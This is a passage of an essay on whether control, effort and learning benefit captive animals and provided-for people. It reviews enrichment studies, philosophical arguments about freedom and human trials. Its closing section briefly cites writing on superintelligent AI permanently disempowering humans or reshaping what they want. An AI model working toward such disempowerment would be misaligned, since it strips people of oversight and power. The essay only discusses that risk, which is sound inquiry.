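Browning and Veit think careful design can deal with most of this, for example by providing several devices, limiting screen time and keeping food available elsewhere. Experience so far suggests that this is difficult. Webber, Cobb and Coe (2022), in *Welfare Through Competence*, report that animals have often ignored, feared or destroyed new devices, and that some devices fell into disuse after a successful start. Wemelsfelder is concerned about the opposite problem, repetitive overuse that resembles addiction. Heavy use therefore does not prove that a game is good for an animal.

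### A box with bolts

*Updating the Five Provisions* now recommends that carers match difficulty to an animal's mental and physical abilities. In an invented example, keepers give a capuchin called Tilly a box with a peanut inside. It opens only if she slides its bolts in the right order. Her meals come in a bowl as usual, so she doesn't need the peanut.

| Bolts | Possible orders | What Tilly does | Difficulty |
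|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Opens the box at once, every time | Too easy |
| 3 | 6 | Fails often on the first day, but succeeds 9 times out of 10 by the fourth | Suitable |
| 6 | 720 | Fails 50 times, scratches herself and shakes the box | Too hard |

Even if Tilly never repeats a mistake, she may need 720 attempts to open the last box. But difficulty also depends on what she already knows. Suppose the keepers add one bolt each time she masters the box, and leave the earlier bolts in the same order. A fourth bolt can go in only four places in the sequence, so she needs at most four attempts to find it. Getting from one bolt to six in this way takes at most:

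2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20 attempts

The six-bolt box that was too hard for Tilly on her first day could be suitable a few weeks later. She can also leave the boxes alone and go to her bowl. If her dinner were in the six-bolt box while it was still too hard for her, she could neither solve the problem nor escape it. The risk of harm is greatest under those conditions.

A suitable task becomes less suitable as the animal masters it. Manteuffel and colleagues describe three phases: the animal discovers that a signal leads to a reward, then refines its response, and finally performs it as a routine. In the last phase, the animal may still look forward to the reward, but its responses can become automatic. Manteuffel and colleagues suggest changing the signal or adding a new action at that point. The timing of a new task also matters, since low-ranking goats needed more attempts to learn when researchers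 had just rearranged their groups.

Computers could make these adjustments for each animal, and Clark suggests starting with training levels, as many human games do. She would also monitor welfare during the task and make it easier or harder if the animal seemed stressed or bored. Monitoring welfare is sensible because we can't tell from a success rate alone whether an animal is contented or pressing compulsively. But boredom and apathy are hard to measure, and an animal that walks away may have found the task too easy or too hard. Animals could also set the level themselves. *Is boredom an animal welfare concern* recommends giving them suitable problems and a choice in how much stimulation they get.

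### Is it the effort that helps?

Most of these tasks combine effort with learning, success, variety and food. If effort itself were good for animals, a lever that takes 20 presses should be better for them than one that takes one press, even when they have nothing more to learn from either. The experiments on earned food suggest otherwise, since rats and budgerigars were more willing to work when the work was light. The macaque that pressed a switch 130,000 times put in far more effort than most captive animals ever do, but few people would think that week was good for it.

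There is more evidence that learning helps. The goats' heart rates changed as they mastered a new task. Faunalytics' *Is Training Zoo Animals Enriching?*, a summary of a paper, concludes that training can be enriching while the animal is still learning. Research on laboratory animals' brains suggests that learning a physical task promotes more new connections between nerve cells than the exercise alone, although more connections don't necessarily mean a happier animal.

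Success seems to matter too. The beagles were excited when their actions worked. Zoo gorillas and chimpanzees scratched and touched themselves more after an error, however difficult the task was. Other studies have linked this behaviour in apes to more complex tasks, but apes probably make more mistakes on those. Apes may therefore get upset because they make mistakes rather than because they have to try hard.

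The evidence suggests that animals benefit more from learning and succeeding than from effort itself, and that variety helps mainly by giving them something new to learn. Effort may be hard to avoid, though, because once a problem takes none, the animal has usually stopped learning from it. Success may also be more satisfying after a struggle. That would explain why the macaques left their food for a more complex maze, but curiosity would explain it equally well.

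An experiment with the pig feeders could test directly whether effort or learning helps. All the pigs would get the same food at the same times and walk the same distance to it. One group would learn a new jingle every week and push the button once. The other two groups would keep their old jingles, with one pushing the button 20 times and the other once. If learning helps, the first group should do better than the group that keeps its jingle and pushes once, and if effort helps, the group that pushes 20 times should also do better than that group.

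## Is control good in itself or only for what it gets an animal?

Suppose the pigs that learned a new jingle every week turned out to be happier than the others. Someone could accept this and still think that learning mattered only because it made them happy, so a keeper who could make them just as happy in some other way would owe them nothing more. Applied to control, the same thought becomes an argument that good enough care would make control unnecessary:

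1. Control matters to an animal only as a means to other things, such as food, safety and comfort.
2. A perfect provider supplies all of those things.
3. An animal with a perfect provider therefore loses nothing by having no control.

Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, imagines Florence, a horse on a nature reserve whose ranger plans every minute of her day to satisfy every desire that matters for her well-being. She gets food, exercise and company, but she never decides anything. If control is good only for what it gets an animal, Florence is as well off as a horse that gets the same things by its own actions, but Wilcox thinks she is not.

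Browning and Veit call freedom an instrumental good if its value lies in what it leads to, and an intrinsic good if it is valuable for its own sake. They accept that if a zoo supplies everything freedom would have helped an animal to get, freedom has no further instrumental value, but they doubt that zoos can do this for great apes, elephants or whales.

People who reject the conclusion may have any of three replies in mind, and each needs a different kind of support.

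| Reply | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control insures the animal against a provider who errs or stops | Animals with control cope better when care goes wrong | They cope no better |
| Animals feel better when they have control, whatever it achieves | Animals with control feel better than others that get the same things at equally good times | Both groups feel the same |
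| Control is part of a good life, even if the animal never feels its absence | An argument about what makes a life good | A better argument against it |

### A ranger who is right 95% of the time

Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, grants for the sake of argument that freedom is only a means to other goods. Schmidt argues that it should still guide how we treat animals, because we cannot always aim at those other goods directly.

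Schmidt borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Carter. One person can choose from many careers, including teaching, while another can only teach or do nothing. Both want to teach. The extra careers are still worth having, because people's tastes change and because whoever decides which careers to leave open may not know what others want. Both reasons apply to animals. A piglet's needs change as it grows, and nobody can ask a horse what she would like. If Florence's ranger makes 20 decisions a day for her and guesses right 95% of the time, he gets about one wrong every day, and Florence has no way to correct him.

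Schmidt also argues that animals without control over sources of stress can become helpless. This argument is less convincing because it relies on the early shock experiments with dogs, which give little reason to worry about a horse that never suffers prolonged harm.

None of this refutes the argument if the provider really is perfect. It gives us reason to doubt that any actual keeper is perfect, but less reason as the keeper improves, just as a bird gains less from checking a second food site when its dish rarely runs out. Schmidt defends only a presumption in favour of freedom, which other considerations can outweigh. One of Schmidt's examples is Tommy, a dog in Santiago de Chile whose family fed him but let him come and go. Tommy visited the neighbours, walked Schmidt home from the top of the street and barked at passing cars. He probably had a better life than a dog shut in a flat,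 but he also risked being killed by a car.

For control to work as insurance, an animal may also need to exercise some of it on ordinary days. An emergency food hatch is no use to a bear that has never learned to open it. Browning and Veit point out that captive animals can lose the ability to act independently, and they cite the success of programmes that prepare animals for release.

### Does being in control feel good?

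Justice Everywhere's *Free as a Bird?* quotes the philosopher Tom Regan comparing a captive wolf fed by a keeper with a wolf that has to use effort and ingenuity to eat. Both satisfy their hunger, but Regan thinks the second wolf also gets satisfaction from working with its pack to get food. A keeper can't give a wolf that satisfaction by feeding it.

If Regan is right, control is still a means, because what matters is the feeling it gives the animal. But then the second premise fails, since nobody can supply that feeling just by providing food. Browning and Veit count good feelings that come from control itself as part of its intrinsic value, and they think many animals probably have them. An animal that acts before it has to tends to survive and breed better, so evolution may well have made such behaviour pleasant.

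They also cite monkeys that, given a light switch, turned the light up when it was low and down when it was high. This looks like a wish for control, as with Kavanau's mice, but the monkeys may simply have enjoyed seeing the light change. A second cage where the light changed at random would help separate the two explanations.

In *Born to Choose*, Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) argue that humans and other animals have an evolved need for control. They compare it to hunger, but say we need control to thrive rather than to survive. Their reasons are that believing we have control helps us cope, that both people and animals like having choices, and that losing choice is stressful.

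Some of the evidence is weak. The polar bears and pandas whose keepers opened a door may have benefited from the extra space or privacy rather than from control. Leotti and colleagues also mention that restraining a rat raises its heart rate and stress hormones and can give it ulcers, even without direct physical injury. But a rat that can't move may be afraid for its life, so we can't infer much from its reaction about a horse on a pleasant schedule it doesn't control.

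In a more relevant experiment, four-month-old babies learned that something they did brought a reward. When the researchers broke the connection, the babies reacted negatively, even if the rewards kept coming. Babies that young are unlikely to have picked up their culture's views about independence. But they had lost control they were used to, and could no longer tell when a reward was due. Florence has never had any control to lose, and she knows her routine.

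An evolved pleasure in control could outlast its usefulness, as the urge to work for food may have done. But animals may also learn to value control. *Born to Choose* allows that experience can change the preference for control, and *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* suggests that a natural liking for choice grows stronger when our actions bring good results. Florence's actions have never brought her anything, so she may want control less than other horses do, and it is risky to infer from her contentment that horses in general don't need control.

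Franks (2019) points out in *What do animals want?* that tests of how hard an animal will work for something may underestimate the value of control, because an animal deciding whether to press a lever for more choice already has a choice. Franks recommends a method that requires fewer decisions, in which the animal learns to associate a place with an experience. For example, marmosets could have a button that turns on a heat lamp in a striped room. In a plain room, a keeper would turn the lamp on whenever they seemed to want it. If having control felt better, the marmosets should later spend more time in the striped room when both rooms are open and neither has a lamp. This would be good evidence that control feels better than attentive care, provided the keeper's timing was as good as the marmosets' own.

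If only the feeling matters, though, an illusion of control might be enough. Leotti and colleagues report that people can benefit from believing they have control even when they have none. The Association for Psychological Science's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions…* describes an experiment in which people tended to feel in control when they picked between options, although their picks did not affect whether they won money. Browning and Veit mention a couple in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five* whom aliens keep on display. The couple enjoy managing a large investment that they wrongly believe is waiting for them on Earth. If control matters only for how it feels, this illusion is as good for them as real control, as long as they never find out.

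### Effectiveness in rats and people

Franks and the psychologist Tory Higgins proposed in 2012 that humans and other animals want more than good outcomes. They also want to learn about the world and to manage what happens in it. Franks (2011), in *Engaging in effectiveness*, had already suggested this as a common basis for human well-being and animal welfare. An individual does well, on this theory, by putting its resources into being effective in three ways:

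- value effectiveness, or getting the results it desires;
- truth effectiveness, or establishing what is real;
- control effectiveness, or managing what happens.

A starling that digs under an opaque cover is trying to find out what is there as well as to get food. Florence gets good results, but she does nothing to obtain them and has little to find out or manage. The theory also explains why a challenge can do harm as well as good, since the animal may be effective or may fail.

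Franks tested the theory on people and rats. People who rated themselves as more effective also reported much higher well-being, but people in a good mood may rate themselves more generously. Rats that more often engaged effectively showed fewer signs of poor welfare. This result doesn't depend on self-ratings, but a frightened or sick rat may do less because it feels bad. In other studies, Franks changed the rats' opportunities for engagement in their home cages. These studies are a better test of cause and effect, though their main purpose was to test a new measure of welfare.

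The theory could support either of two replies to the perfect-provider argument. One is that being effective makes animals feel better, which researchers can test with experiments like the one with the marmosets. The other is that a good life consists of being effective. In that case, Florence is badly off however she feels, and the correlations with well-being are irrelevant.

### A loss that the animal never feels

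Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, thinks that freedom can be good in itself for people, but not for most animals. His example is Truman Burbank in the film *The Truman Show*, who has a pleasant life without knowing that it is a television programme and that his wife and friends are actors. Most of us think he would be better off knowing the truth, even if it made him less happy. Cochrane explains this by saying that people can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, and Truman can't do so freely.

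Cochrane argues that most animals have desires but can't reflect on them. In his view, raising a child from birth to be a gymnast therefore wrongs her in a way that raising a horse for show-jumping does not, as long as the horse doesn't suffer. He thinks great apes, whales and dolphins may be exceptions, and would ban keeping them as a precaution. He also thinks other animals can have a strong instrumental interest in freedom. For example, a polar bear in a small enclosure is badly off because it is frustrated, and that frustration is reason enough to act.

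Florence is a better test of what freedom is worth than Truman, because nobody deceives her, while Truman also lacks honest friends and a real marriage. Cochrane's example of a contented animal, a pet dog with a loving owner, doesn't settle Florence's case, because the dog still has quite a lot of control. He can go after food, comfort and company, though his owner has the final say. Cochrane may be right that the dog doesn't need liberty, but an animal that could never act on any of its desires might still lose something.

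In *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* (2016), Giroux replied to Cochrane that a being needs only the capacity for agency to have an interest in freedom. Giroux takes freedom to mean that no one interferes with the being, or that no one has the power to interfere at will. Schmidt finds it harder to see why an animal should care about a power to interfere that its owner never uses.

Wilcox likewise argues that if self-determination is good in itself for people, it should also be good in itself for animals that can act for themselves, unless there is a morally relevant difference between them. Cochrane thinks the ability to reflect on one's goals is such a difference. If we value people's freedom because they have plans for their lives, most animals are excluded, but a horse may qualify if we value it because people do things for themselves.

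Wilcox adds that the ranger can satisfy only the desires Florence has. With more freedom, she might have come to want a swim in a particular lake or the company of a particular horse. That is true, but a new desire isn't obviously a gain. We don't do people a favour by making them thirsty and then giving them a drink. To be a gain, the swim would have to be better than anything on the ranger's timetable, and if it were better only because it gave her more pleasure, the ranger would have failed to provide perfectly.

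No welfare experiment can establish that control is good for an animal that never feels its absence. Suppose researchers compared Florence with a free horse and found no difference in cortisol, health, judgement bias or preferences. Someone who thinks control is good even for such an animal would say that Florence was still worse off, because none of those measures was meant to detect the loss. If the free horse did better on one of them, the result would support one of the other replies.

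Browning and Veit propose comparing the welfare of wild and captive animals that have equal access to resources and opportunities. If the wild animals fared better, freedom itself might be contributing something. But Browning and Veit define welfare by how animals feel, so the comparison could show only that freedom feels good. They reject definitions based on natural living partly because, under those definitions, captivity is bad whatever researchers find. Such definitions could still be true, even though this makes them useless for research.

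Asking individuals to rate their own lives wouldn't help either. Rault and colleagues discuss eudaimonia, Aristotle's idea of a life that goes well as a whole, and note that researchers measure it in people by self-report. But Truman would have rated his life highly while he didn't know that others controlled it.

Evidence can still bear on parts of the philosophical argument. If experiments showed that gorillas reflect on their goals, Cochrane would have to accept that freedom is good in itself for them. He mentions anecdotes of gorillas expressing regret but finds them inconclusive. But no experiment could show that reflecting on one's goals is what makes freedom valuable.

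### Breeding the wish away

Franks asks whether a pig that wanted to live in a gestation stall would have good welfare. Gene editing might soon make such a pig possible, and people have been changing animals' wants through breeding for thousands of years. Farmers bred livestock that were less inclined to flee, and White Leghorn hens explore less than jungle fowl. Breeders have also created needs, such as a greyhound's urge to run.

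If control matters only because animals are frustrated without it, removing the frustration would work as well as providing control. But that may not be enough, because an animal can miss out on pleasure without being frustrated. The engineered pig would need to enjoy her stall as much as another pig enjoys rooting in a wood. If she did, someone who judges welfare by feelings would have to accept that she was doing just as well. Wilcox could still object that she had no say in her life. She would also be less able to look after herself if the farmer stopped coming, so control could still be useful to her even though she didn't want it.

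Satisfying a real desire can leave its cause in place, a further problem that Franks illustrates with two sets of studies on rats. In studies from the 1960s, rats worked hard to get opioids. In later experiments, rats that had companions and complex surroundings avoided the drugs. The drugs may have been a substitute for something missing from an ordinary cage, and a keeper who supplied them would not have provided what was missing.

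A lack of desire is also hard to interpret. In experiments by Franks and colleagues, the rats that did most to keep their surroundings dark, which is safer for a rat, were the least stressed. A rat that does little to keep itself safe may feel no need to, or it may be coping badly. In the first case a keeper should leave it alone, and in the second try to restore its motivation. The same doubt would apply to an animal that had stopped trying to control anything after training or medication.

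Gus, a polar bear in Central Park, kept swimming in figure eights, and his keepers gave him both Prozac and things to do. If Prozac alone had stopped the figure eights, he might have been content, or he might have felt too dull to swim.

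## Do people whose needs are met also need control and effort?

Unlike animals, people can tell researchers how they feel, so researchers don't have to infer their mood from behavior alone. But researchers can't pick a thousand people at random and meet all their needs for ten years. The closest experiments either took place where others already provided for people, such as nursing homes and refugee camps, or gave people extra money and tracked what happened.

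### Houseplants in a nursing home

Langer and Rodin described the most famous of these experiments in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that nursing-home residents were frail partly because they had so few decisions to make. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, they chose two floors with similar residents in a Connecticut home and randomly assigned a treatment to each. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, let them make some choices and gave them plants to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff looked after the plants.

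The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active, and seemed to feel better. By the researchers' overall measure, 93% of them improved within three weeks, while 71% of those on the other floor got worse. Rodin and Langer went back after 18 months and reported in 1977 that the benefits had lasted. By then, 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor (30%).

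The 1977 paper overstated how unlikely that difference was. It reported a z-score of 3.14, and chance alone would produce a score at least that far from zero only about once in 600 studies. A correction a year later changed the score to 1.73, which chance would produce about once in 12 studies, too often to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. Green (2014) ran a more common test on the same deaths, and the difference again missed that threshold.

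Hall's *Hotels and houseplants* reports that other papers have cited the original more than 900 times and the correction perhaps three times. With only 20 deaths, the original study's results are compatible with a large effect on mortality or with none, so they don't establish Hall's conclusion that there was no true effect.

Even the corrected score overstates the evidence, because it treats the 91 residents as independent cases. They lived on two floors, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between Vasiljkovich's cages of rats. As Hall points out, one floor may have had fitter residents or better staff. The World Database of Happiness lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51% for the 1976 experiment. The psychologist James Coyne told *The New York Times* that the study would not meet today's standards, though he said the same of much psychology from the 1970s,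 including his own.

The experiment also combined a talk, some choices and a plant, so it cannot show which of them helped. Residents on the second floor may have done badly because someone in authority had just told them that the staff were responsible for their lives. A third floor that heard neither talk would have helped rule this out.

### Visits that residents could schedule

Schulz (1976) ran a smaller but better designed experiment with 40 residents of a retirement home, whom he assigned to groups individually. Over about two months, students visited three of the four groups. Residents in the first group decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted. The second group got similar visits and knew about them in advance, but couldn't choose the timing. The third group's visits were unannounced, and the fourth group had no visits. The design resembles a yoked experiment with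 a warning tone, but with something pleasant instead of a shock.

The residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health and mood than those who had surprise visits or none, but no better than those who only knew when to expect a visitor. Each group had about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of control. Still, it suggests that some of what looks like a need for control is a wish to know what is coming, which a good provider could satisfy with a timetable.

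Schulz and Hanusa (1978) checked on the residents two to three and a half years after the visits had ended. The two groups that had benefited had declined sharply, while the other two had stayed about the same. Losing the student's company can't be the whole reason, because the residents with surprise visits lost that too without declining. Perhaps the groups that declined had come to count on the visits. The groups were very small by then, so a few illnesses could have changed the result, but the decline resembles what happens to some animals that lose enrichment. Langer and Rodin's residents could keep making decisions after the researchers left, which may be why nobody saw a similar decline in them.

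### Choosing a treatment

Medical and psychological research provides much larger samples for testing choice. In 44 randomised trials with 46,729 adults, some participants chose part of their treatment or programme and others had no choice. They chose between, for example, group and individual sessions for heart disease, or between a drug and psychotherapy. The combined results, from the trials that reported enough data, were:

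| Outcome | Trials | Effect of having a choice (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping out | 17 | 32% less likely (15% to 46%) |
| Keeping to the programme | 8 | 15% more likely (1% to 30%) |
| Satisfaction | 9 | 0.13 standard deviations higher (0.00 to 0.26) |
| Mood | 11 | 0.02 standard deviations better (from 0.14 better to 0.09 worse) |

Choice therefore seems to keep people in a programme without making them noticeably happier. If 100 in every 1,000 people would drop out without a choice, about 68 would with one. Fewer dropouts matter to a clinic, but they don't show that people's lives are better. Someone may stay because the programme suits them, or because quitting would mean admitting they chose badly.

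The evidence on mood was low quality, and the trials differed a lot. One decision about a treatment is also small compared with having no say over when you eat or go to bed. The lack of effect on mood in these trials therefore doesn't show that people could do without choice altogether, but it does make it less likely that choosing reliably lifts mood, whatever the choice is about. The results from Perdue's monkeys suggested something similar when the computer copied their own task order.

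### Paid work or the same money without it

Work involves more effort than picking a treatment. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, compared it with cash among 745 Rohingya refugees, members of a mostly Muslim minority who had fled Myanmar for camps in Bangladesh. The researchers assigned whole blocks of the camps at random to one of three groups for eight weeks:

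- In 83 blocks, participants had a job for about three days a week. Four times a day they walked around their block and recorded on picture sheets what 15 neighbours were doing. This took about 2.5 hours a day and paid 450 taka (about $5.30) a week on average.
- In 33 blocks, participants got 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey.
- In the other 33 blocks, they got 50 taka a week for the survey.

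The main outcome was an index of seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and a sense of control over one's life. Compared with the group that got 50 taka, the index rose by 0.21 in the group with jobs and by 0.06 in the group with cash, and the smaller increase could have been chance. Subtracting one from the other gives an estimate of what the work added beyond the pay:

0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15

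Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among people with jobs, while a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers in the same camps reduced it by 0.15. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Those tests are useful because a worker who wants to please the employer can exaggerate her happiness more easily than she can raise her test scores. Life satisfaction rose with cash as well as with work, so work did not have an advantage on every measure.

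After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week of work, using a procedure that gave them a reason to be honest about the lowest wage they would accept. Ninety-seven percent wanted to work, and about 70% of all the workers would do it for nothing (66% in the paper's abstract). The researchers then offered those willing to work unpaid up to 200 taka to do a short survey instead. Fifty-five percent of all the workers would still rather work for nothing than take 200 taka, roughly what the average participant had in savings at the start.

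That goes further than contrafreeloading, because these refugees gave up money to work. Some may have hoped the work would lead to a real job, although the researchers had told them there would be no more work. Hussam and colleagues tested this by giving half the participants a certificate to show future employers, but the certificate made no difference to the workers' well-being. Six weeks later, the former workers were no more likely than the cash group to have a job or expect one.

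### How closely the refugees match the animals

This is the human experiment most similar to the yoked experiments with animals, because two groups got the same money but one had to do much more to get it. It also avoids the problem of badly timed rewards, because both groups collected their money once a week and could keep it until they wanted something.

The match is weaker on control. Both groups had to do something to get their money, though the cash group's action was trivial and the workers' task took much more effort. The workers also did not choose their task or their working days. The experiment is therefore better evidence about having a job than about having control.

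Disappointment may also have affected the results. Every participant heard about all three groups and saw the random number that decided which one they joined. Some people in the cash group may have felt worse because they had just missed out on a job, much as Bo might have been better off with no button than with a useless one. Others may have felt lucky to be paid for doing so little.

The greatest limitation is that these people's needs were not met. They lived in tents on rations of rice, lentils and oil, and sold some of the rations to buy salt and vegetables. At the start, 78% of them screened positive for depression. They could not legally take formal jobs, and the study accepted only people who had not worked in the previous two weeks. A typical man in the sample spent 2.5 hours a day sitting completely idle. In that respect the refugees were more like mink in plain cages than like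 animals with everything they need.

Poverty could bias the result in either direction. We might expect people that poor to value cash more than anyone else, which makes their willingness to work for nothing more impressive. But someone with money, free movement and plenty of hobbies might gain little from counting neighbours. The participants who had been most idle before the experiment did not benefit more than the others, which is some evidence that relief from boredom was not the main reason they benefited. Still, none of the participants had as many things to do as a well-off person in a free country.

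### People often avoid effort

*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people rated how much mental effort a task took and how unpleasant it was. The tasks ranged from learning to use new technology to playing virtual-reality games. Tasks that took more effort were generally more unpleasant, and this held for many kinds of people and tasks.

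This is strong evidence against the idea that people enjoy effort as such, but weaker evidence that they would be better off without it. The ratings of unpleasantness came from questions about frustration, stress and similar feelings during the task, and someone who found a task unpleasant at the time may still be glad to have done it. Hard tasks also produce more mistakes, so the frustration may come from failing rather than from trying, as it may in zoo apes.

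People sometimes work for what they could have free. Luck Lab says that they will work for candy or coins even with a free supply beside them. Singh's 1970 experiment tested children as well as rats, and both preferred pressing a lever to waiting. The usual reference for adults is *Contrafreeloading in Humans* (1981) by Tarte, who had earlier worked with Coburn on the study of rats from bare cages. But pressing a lever for a few minutes is weak evidence of what someone wants from life, because a person in a laboratory has little else to do, probably doesn't need the coins, and may assume that the experimenter wants to see the apparatus used.

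Hsee, Yang and Wang (2010), in *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness*, compared what people chose with how they felt afterwards. Students had about 15 minutes to fill between two surveys. They could hand in the first survey nearby and wait, or walk to a more distant place to hand it in, and they got a sweet either way. Only about a third walked when both places offered the same sweets, but more than half did when each offered a different kind, apparently because they now had an excuse. Those who walked felt happier afterwards. In another version, the researchers decided who would be busy and who would be idle, and the busy people were still happier.

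So people, perhaps like cats with food puzzles, may avoid an activity that would make them feel better. The students who had to walk also benefited, even though they had no control over it. But the alternative was to sit and wait for a quarter of an hour, which is very dull. Hussam and colleagues make this point about such experiments, and say their own participants could carry on with their normal lives instead of sitting in an empty room.

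### Lottery winners and monthly cash

*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that large prizes made Swedish lottery players more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign of the effect fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. The researchers surveyed players between five and 22 years after a draw. Because chance determined who won, they could compare winners with similar players who had won less or nothing. If people needed to work for a living to be happy, we would expect large prizes to harm them.

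Most winners kept working, though. An earlier study of Swedish winners found that a $100,000 prize reduced annual earnings by only about $1,000. The happiness of lottery winners is therefore poor evidence about life without work, although it shows that people can have much more than they earned without becoming miserable.

Regular payments have had less consistent effects. In a trial in Texas and Illinois, 1,000 people on low incomes got $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others got $50 a month. According to *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), the $1,000 group worked on average a little over an hour less per week than the $50 group, and spent more time on leisure. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the $1,000 group's stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but this benefit was gone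 by the second. In a German trial that reported in 2025, just over 100 people got €1,200 a month for three years. They worked about as much as the comparison group and were more satisfied with their lives.

In poorer countries, cash has modest benefits for mental health on average. A review by McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2020), cited by Hussam and colleagues, estimated that transfers large enough to double what people consume improve mental health by 0.12 standard deviations. The estimate from the refugee camps was lower, at 0.06, but it was imprecise.

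None of these trials suggests that unearned income does serious psychological harm. However, money differs from the food a keeper leaves in a bowl because the recipient decides what to do with it. A lottery winner can leave a job she hates, retrain as a carpenter or keep everything as it was, so wealth gives her more control as well as providing for her. Although these studies are a good test of whether people need to earn their living, they are therefore a poor test of whether people need control. To test that, we would have to compare the winners with people who were given the same houses, holidays and meals without being able to choose them.

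### What a job supplies besides pay

Hussam and colleagues quote a woman from Marienthal, an Austrian town that lost its industry in the depression of the 1930s. She said the day she got back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and not only for the money. Marie Jahoda, who studied the town, later argued that a job also gives people a structure for their day, contact with people outside their family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. An experiment that gives people a job changes most of these at once.

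The human studies isolate some of these ingredients better than others:

| Ingredient | Most relevant evidence | Did the study isolate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Residents who scheduled visits did no better than those who knew the schedule | Yes, but in very small groups |
| Choice | Choosing a treatment reduced drop-out but barely affected mood | Mostly, though people who chose may have got treatments that suited them better |
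| Effort | Refugees with jobs did better than those with cash | No, because the job supplied other things too |
| Company | Refugees with jobs had about half a conversation more per day than those with cash | No, and the difference could be chance |
| Status | Refugees with jobs ranked themselves as more valuable to their families | No, because nobody assigned status separately |
| Structure | A calendar of working days did not help refugees who had jobs | Only partly, because all of them had the structure of a job |

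Status within the family is the best-supported explanation for the refugees' results. Hussam and colleagues asked participants to rank their own value to their family on a scale where the most valuable person was a 10. Work raised men's rankings of themselves and cash lowered them, while women's rose with either. Men's symptoms of depression also fell a lot with work and rose slightly with cash, whereas women's fell modestly with either. Most families there expect men to be the breadwinners, so a man may feel that a handout makes him less useful. Women were expected to earn less, so cash alone may have been enough to raise their standing.

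If that is right, part of the benefit comes from what a community expects of its members, and may not extend to a man living where nobody thinks less of him for not earning money. The refugees are also harder to compare with animals, because a rat with a lever may have more control than its yoked partner but probably isn't concerned about its family's respect.

The work itself seems to have mattered too. Workers' reported well-being fell by about 0.1 standard deviations with each day since they had last worked, and their reported stress rose. If they had benefited only from being able to call themselves employed, a few days off should have made no difference. The job was simple, and after two weeks the workers made few mistakes, so there was soon little left to learn. Yet they reported fewer days of illness from the first week to the last. This fits poorly with the evidence that learning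 helps animals more than effort does. But days of illness are only one measure, and walking about may have kept people healthier.

To test whether effort helps, researchers could give everyone the same job title, pay and hours, but give some people a harder task. They would have to keep that task within people's abilities, or they would be testing the effect of failure.

Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organised a similar activity themselves. They had time, and it cost nothing to walk around and see what their neighbours were doing. Apparently they did not, which makes sense because there is little point in filling in sheets that nobody will read. The researchers had told the workers that aid organisations would use the information to improve services. The workers may therefore have cared more about being useful to someone than about being busy.

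## Does the animal evidence show that people provided for by AI would need agency?

If the refugees who recorded their neighbours' activities benefited partly from being useful, people could lose more than their wages to advanced AI. If AI did that recording and nearly everything else better than people, there would be little that anyone needed a person to do. Writers who worry about this often cite captive animals, but they make two quite different claims.

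The weak claim is that people whose needs AI met would be happier if they also had some control and some challenges they could master. The strong claim is that people without real power and real stakes would decline however well AI looked after them, losing their drive, skills and perhaps even the wish to have children. A man who happily spends his days restoring old boats has the control and challenge that the weak claim describes. Someone who makes the strong claim would still worry about him, because nothing important depends on his boats and he has no say in anything beyond them.

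### Who makes each claim, and who doubts them

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) come close to the weak claim. They found that students were less satisfied when a chatbot did the creative part of their writing, and they suspect that people will want to use their own judgement however good AI becomes. But they are writing about work rather than a life without it.

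*Is Silicon Valley Building Universe 25?* predicts that AI will displace almost everyone who has a meaningful vocation. It argues that if mice need challenges, people must need them even more, because people are so much more complicated. It also cites the sociologist Émile Durkheim's view that people who lose the norms and structures around them can lose their sense of purpose and sometimes kill themselves.

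*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* is about people's control over the world, which it calls "agency", more than their happiness. It argues that AI could erode this control even when it does what its users intend. It also says that researchers try to represent people's values accurately but overlook that those values change. Much as a breeder might produce a pig that likes its stall, an AI could then satisfy people perfectly while changing what they want.

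*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people may well lose power to AI for good but would still live well if the AI cared about them at least slightly. A superintelligent AI would need few of its resources to keep them in comfort, and a good provider would leave some problems unsolved so that people still had challenges. But people would permanently lose most of the resources of the reachable universe, and with them the chance to grow into minds as powerful as the strongest AIs. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that people can keep agency over their actions even if an AI predicts those actions or carries them out, since the physical world already carries out everything we do.

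### Calhoun's mouse utopia

The animal case people cite most often in this debate is Universe 25, a colony of mice at the US National Institute of Mental Health. Calhoun's *Death Squared* describes a square pen, 2.57 metres on each side, with metal walls too high for the mice to climb. Wire tunnels led up the walls to 256 nest boxes, each of which held 15 mice comfortably, giving shelter for 3,840. Calhoun calculated that food would not run short until there were 9,500 mice, or water until there were 6,144. He kept out predators, heated the building in winter and supplied paper strips for nests. On 9 July 1968 he put in four pairs of mice.

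| Day | State of the colony |
|---|---|
| 0 | Eight mice enter the pen |
| 104 | First litters |
| 315 | 620 mice; growth slows sharply |
| 560 | Growth stops at about 2,200 mice |
| 600 | Birth of the last mouse to survive past weaning |
| About 920 | Last conception |
| 1,444 | 122 mice left |

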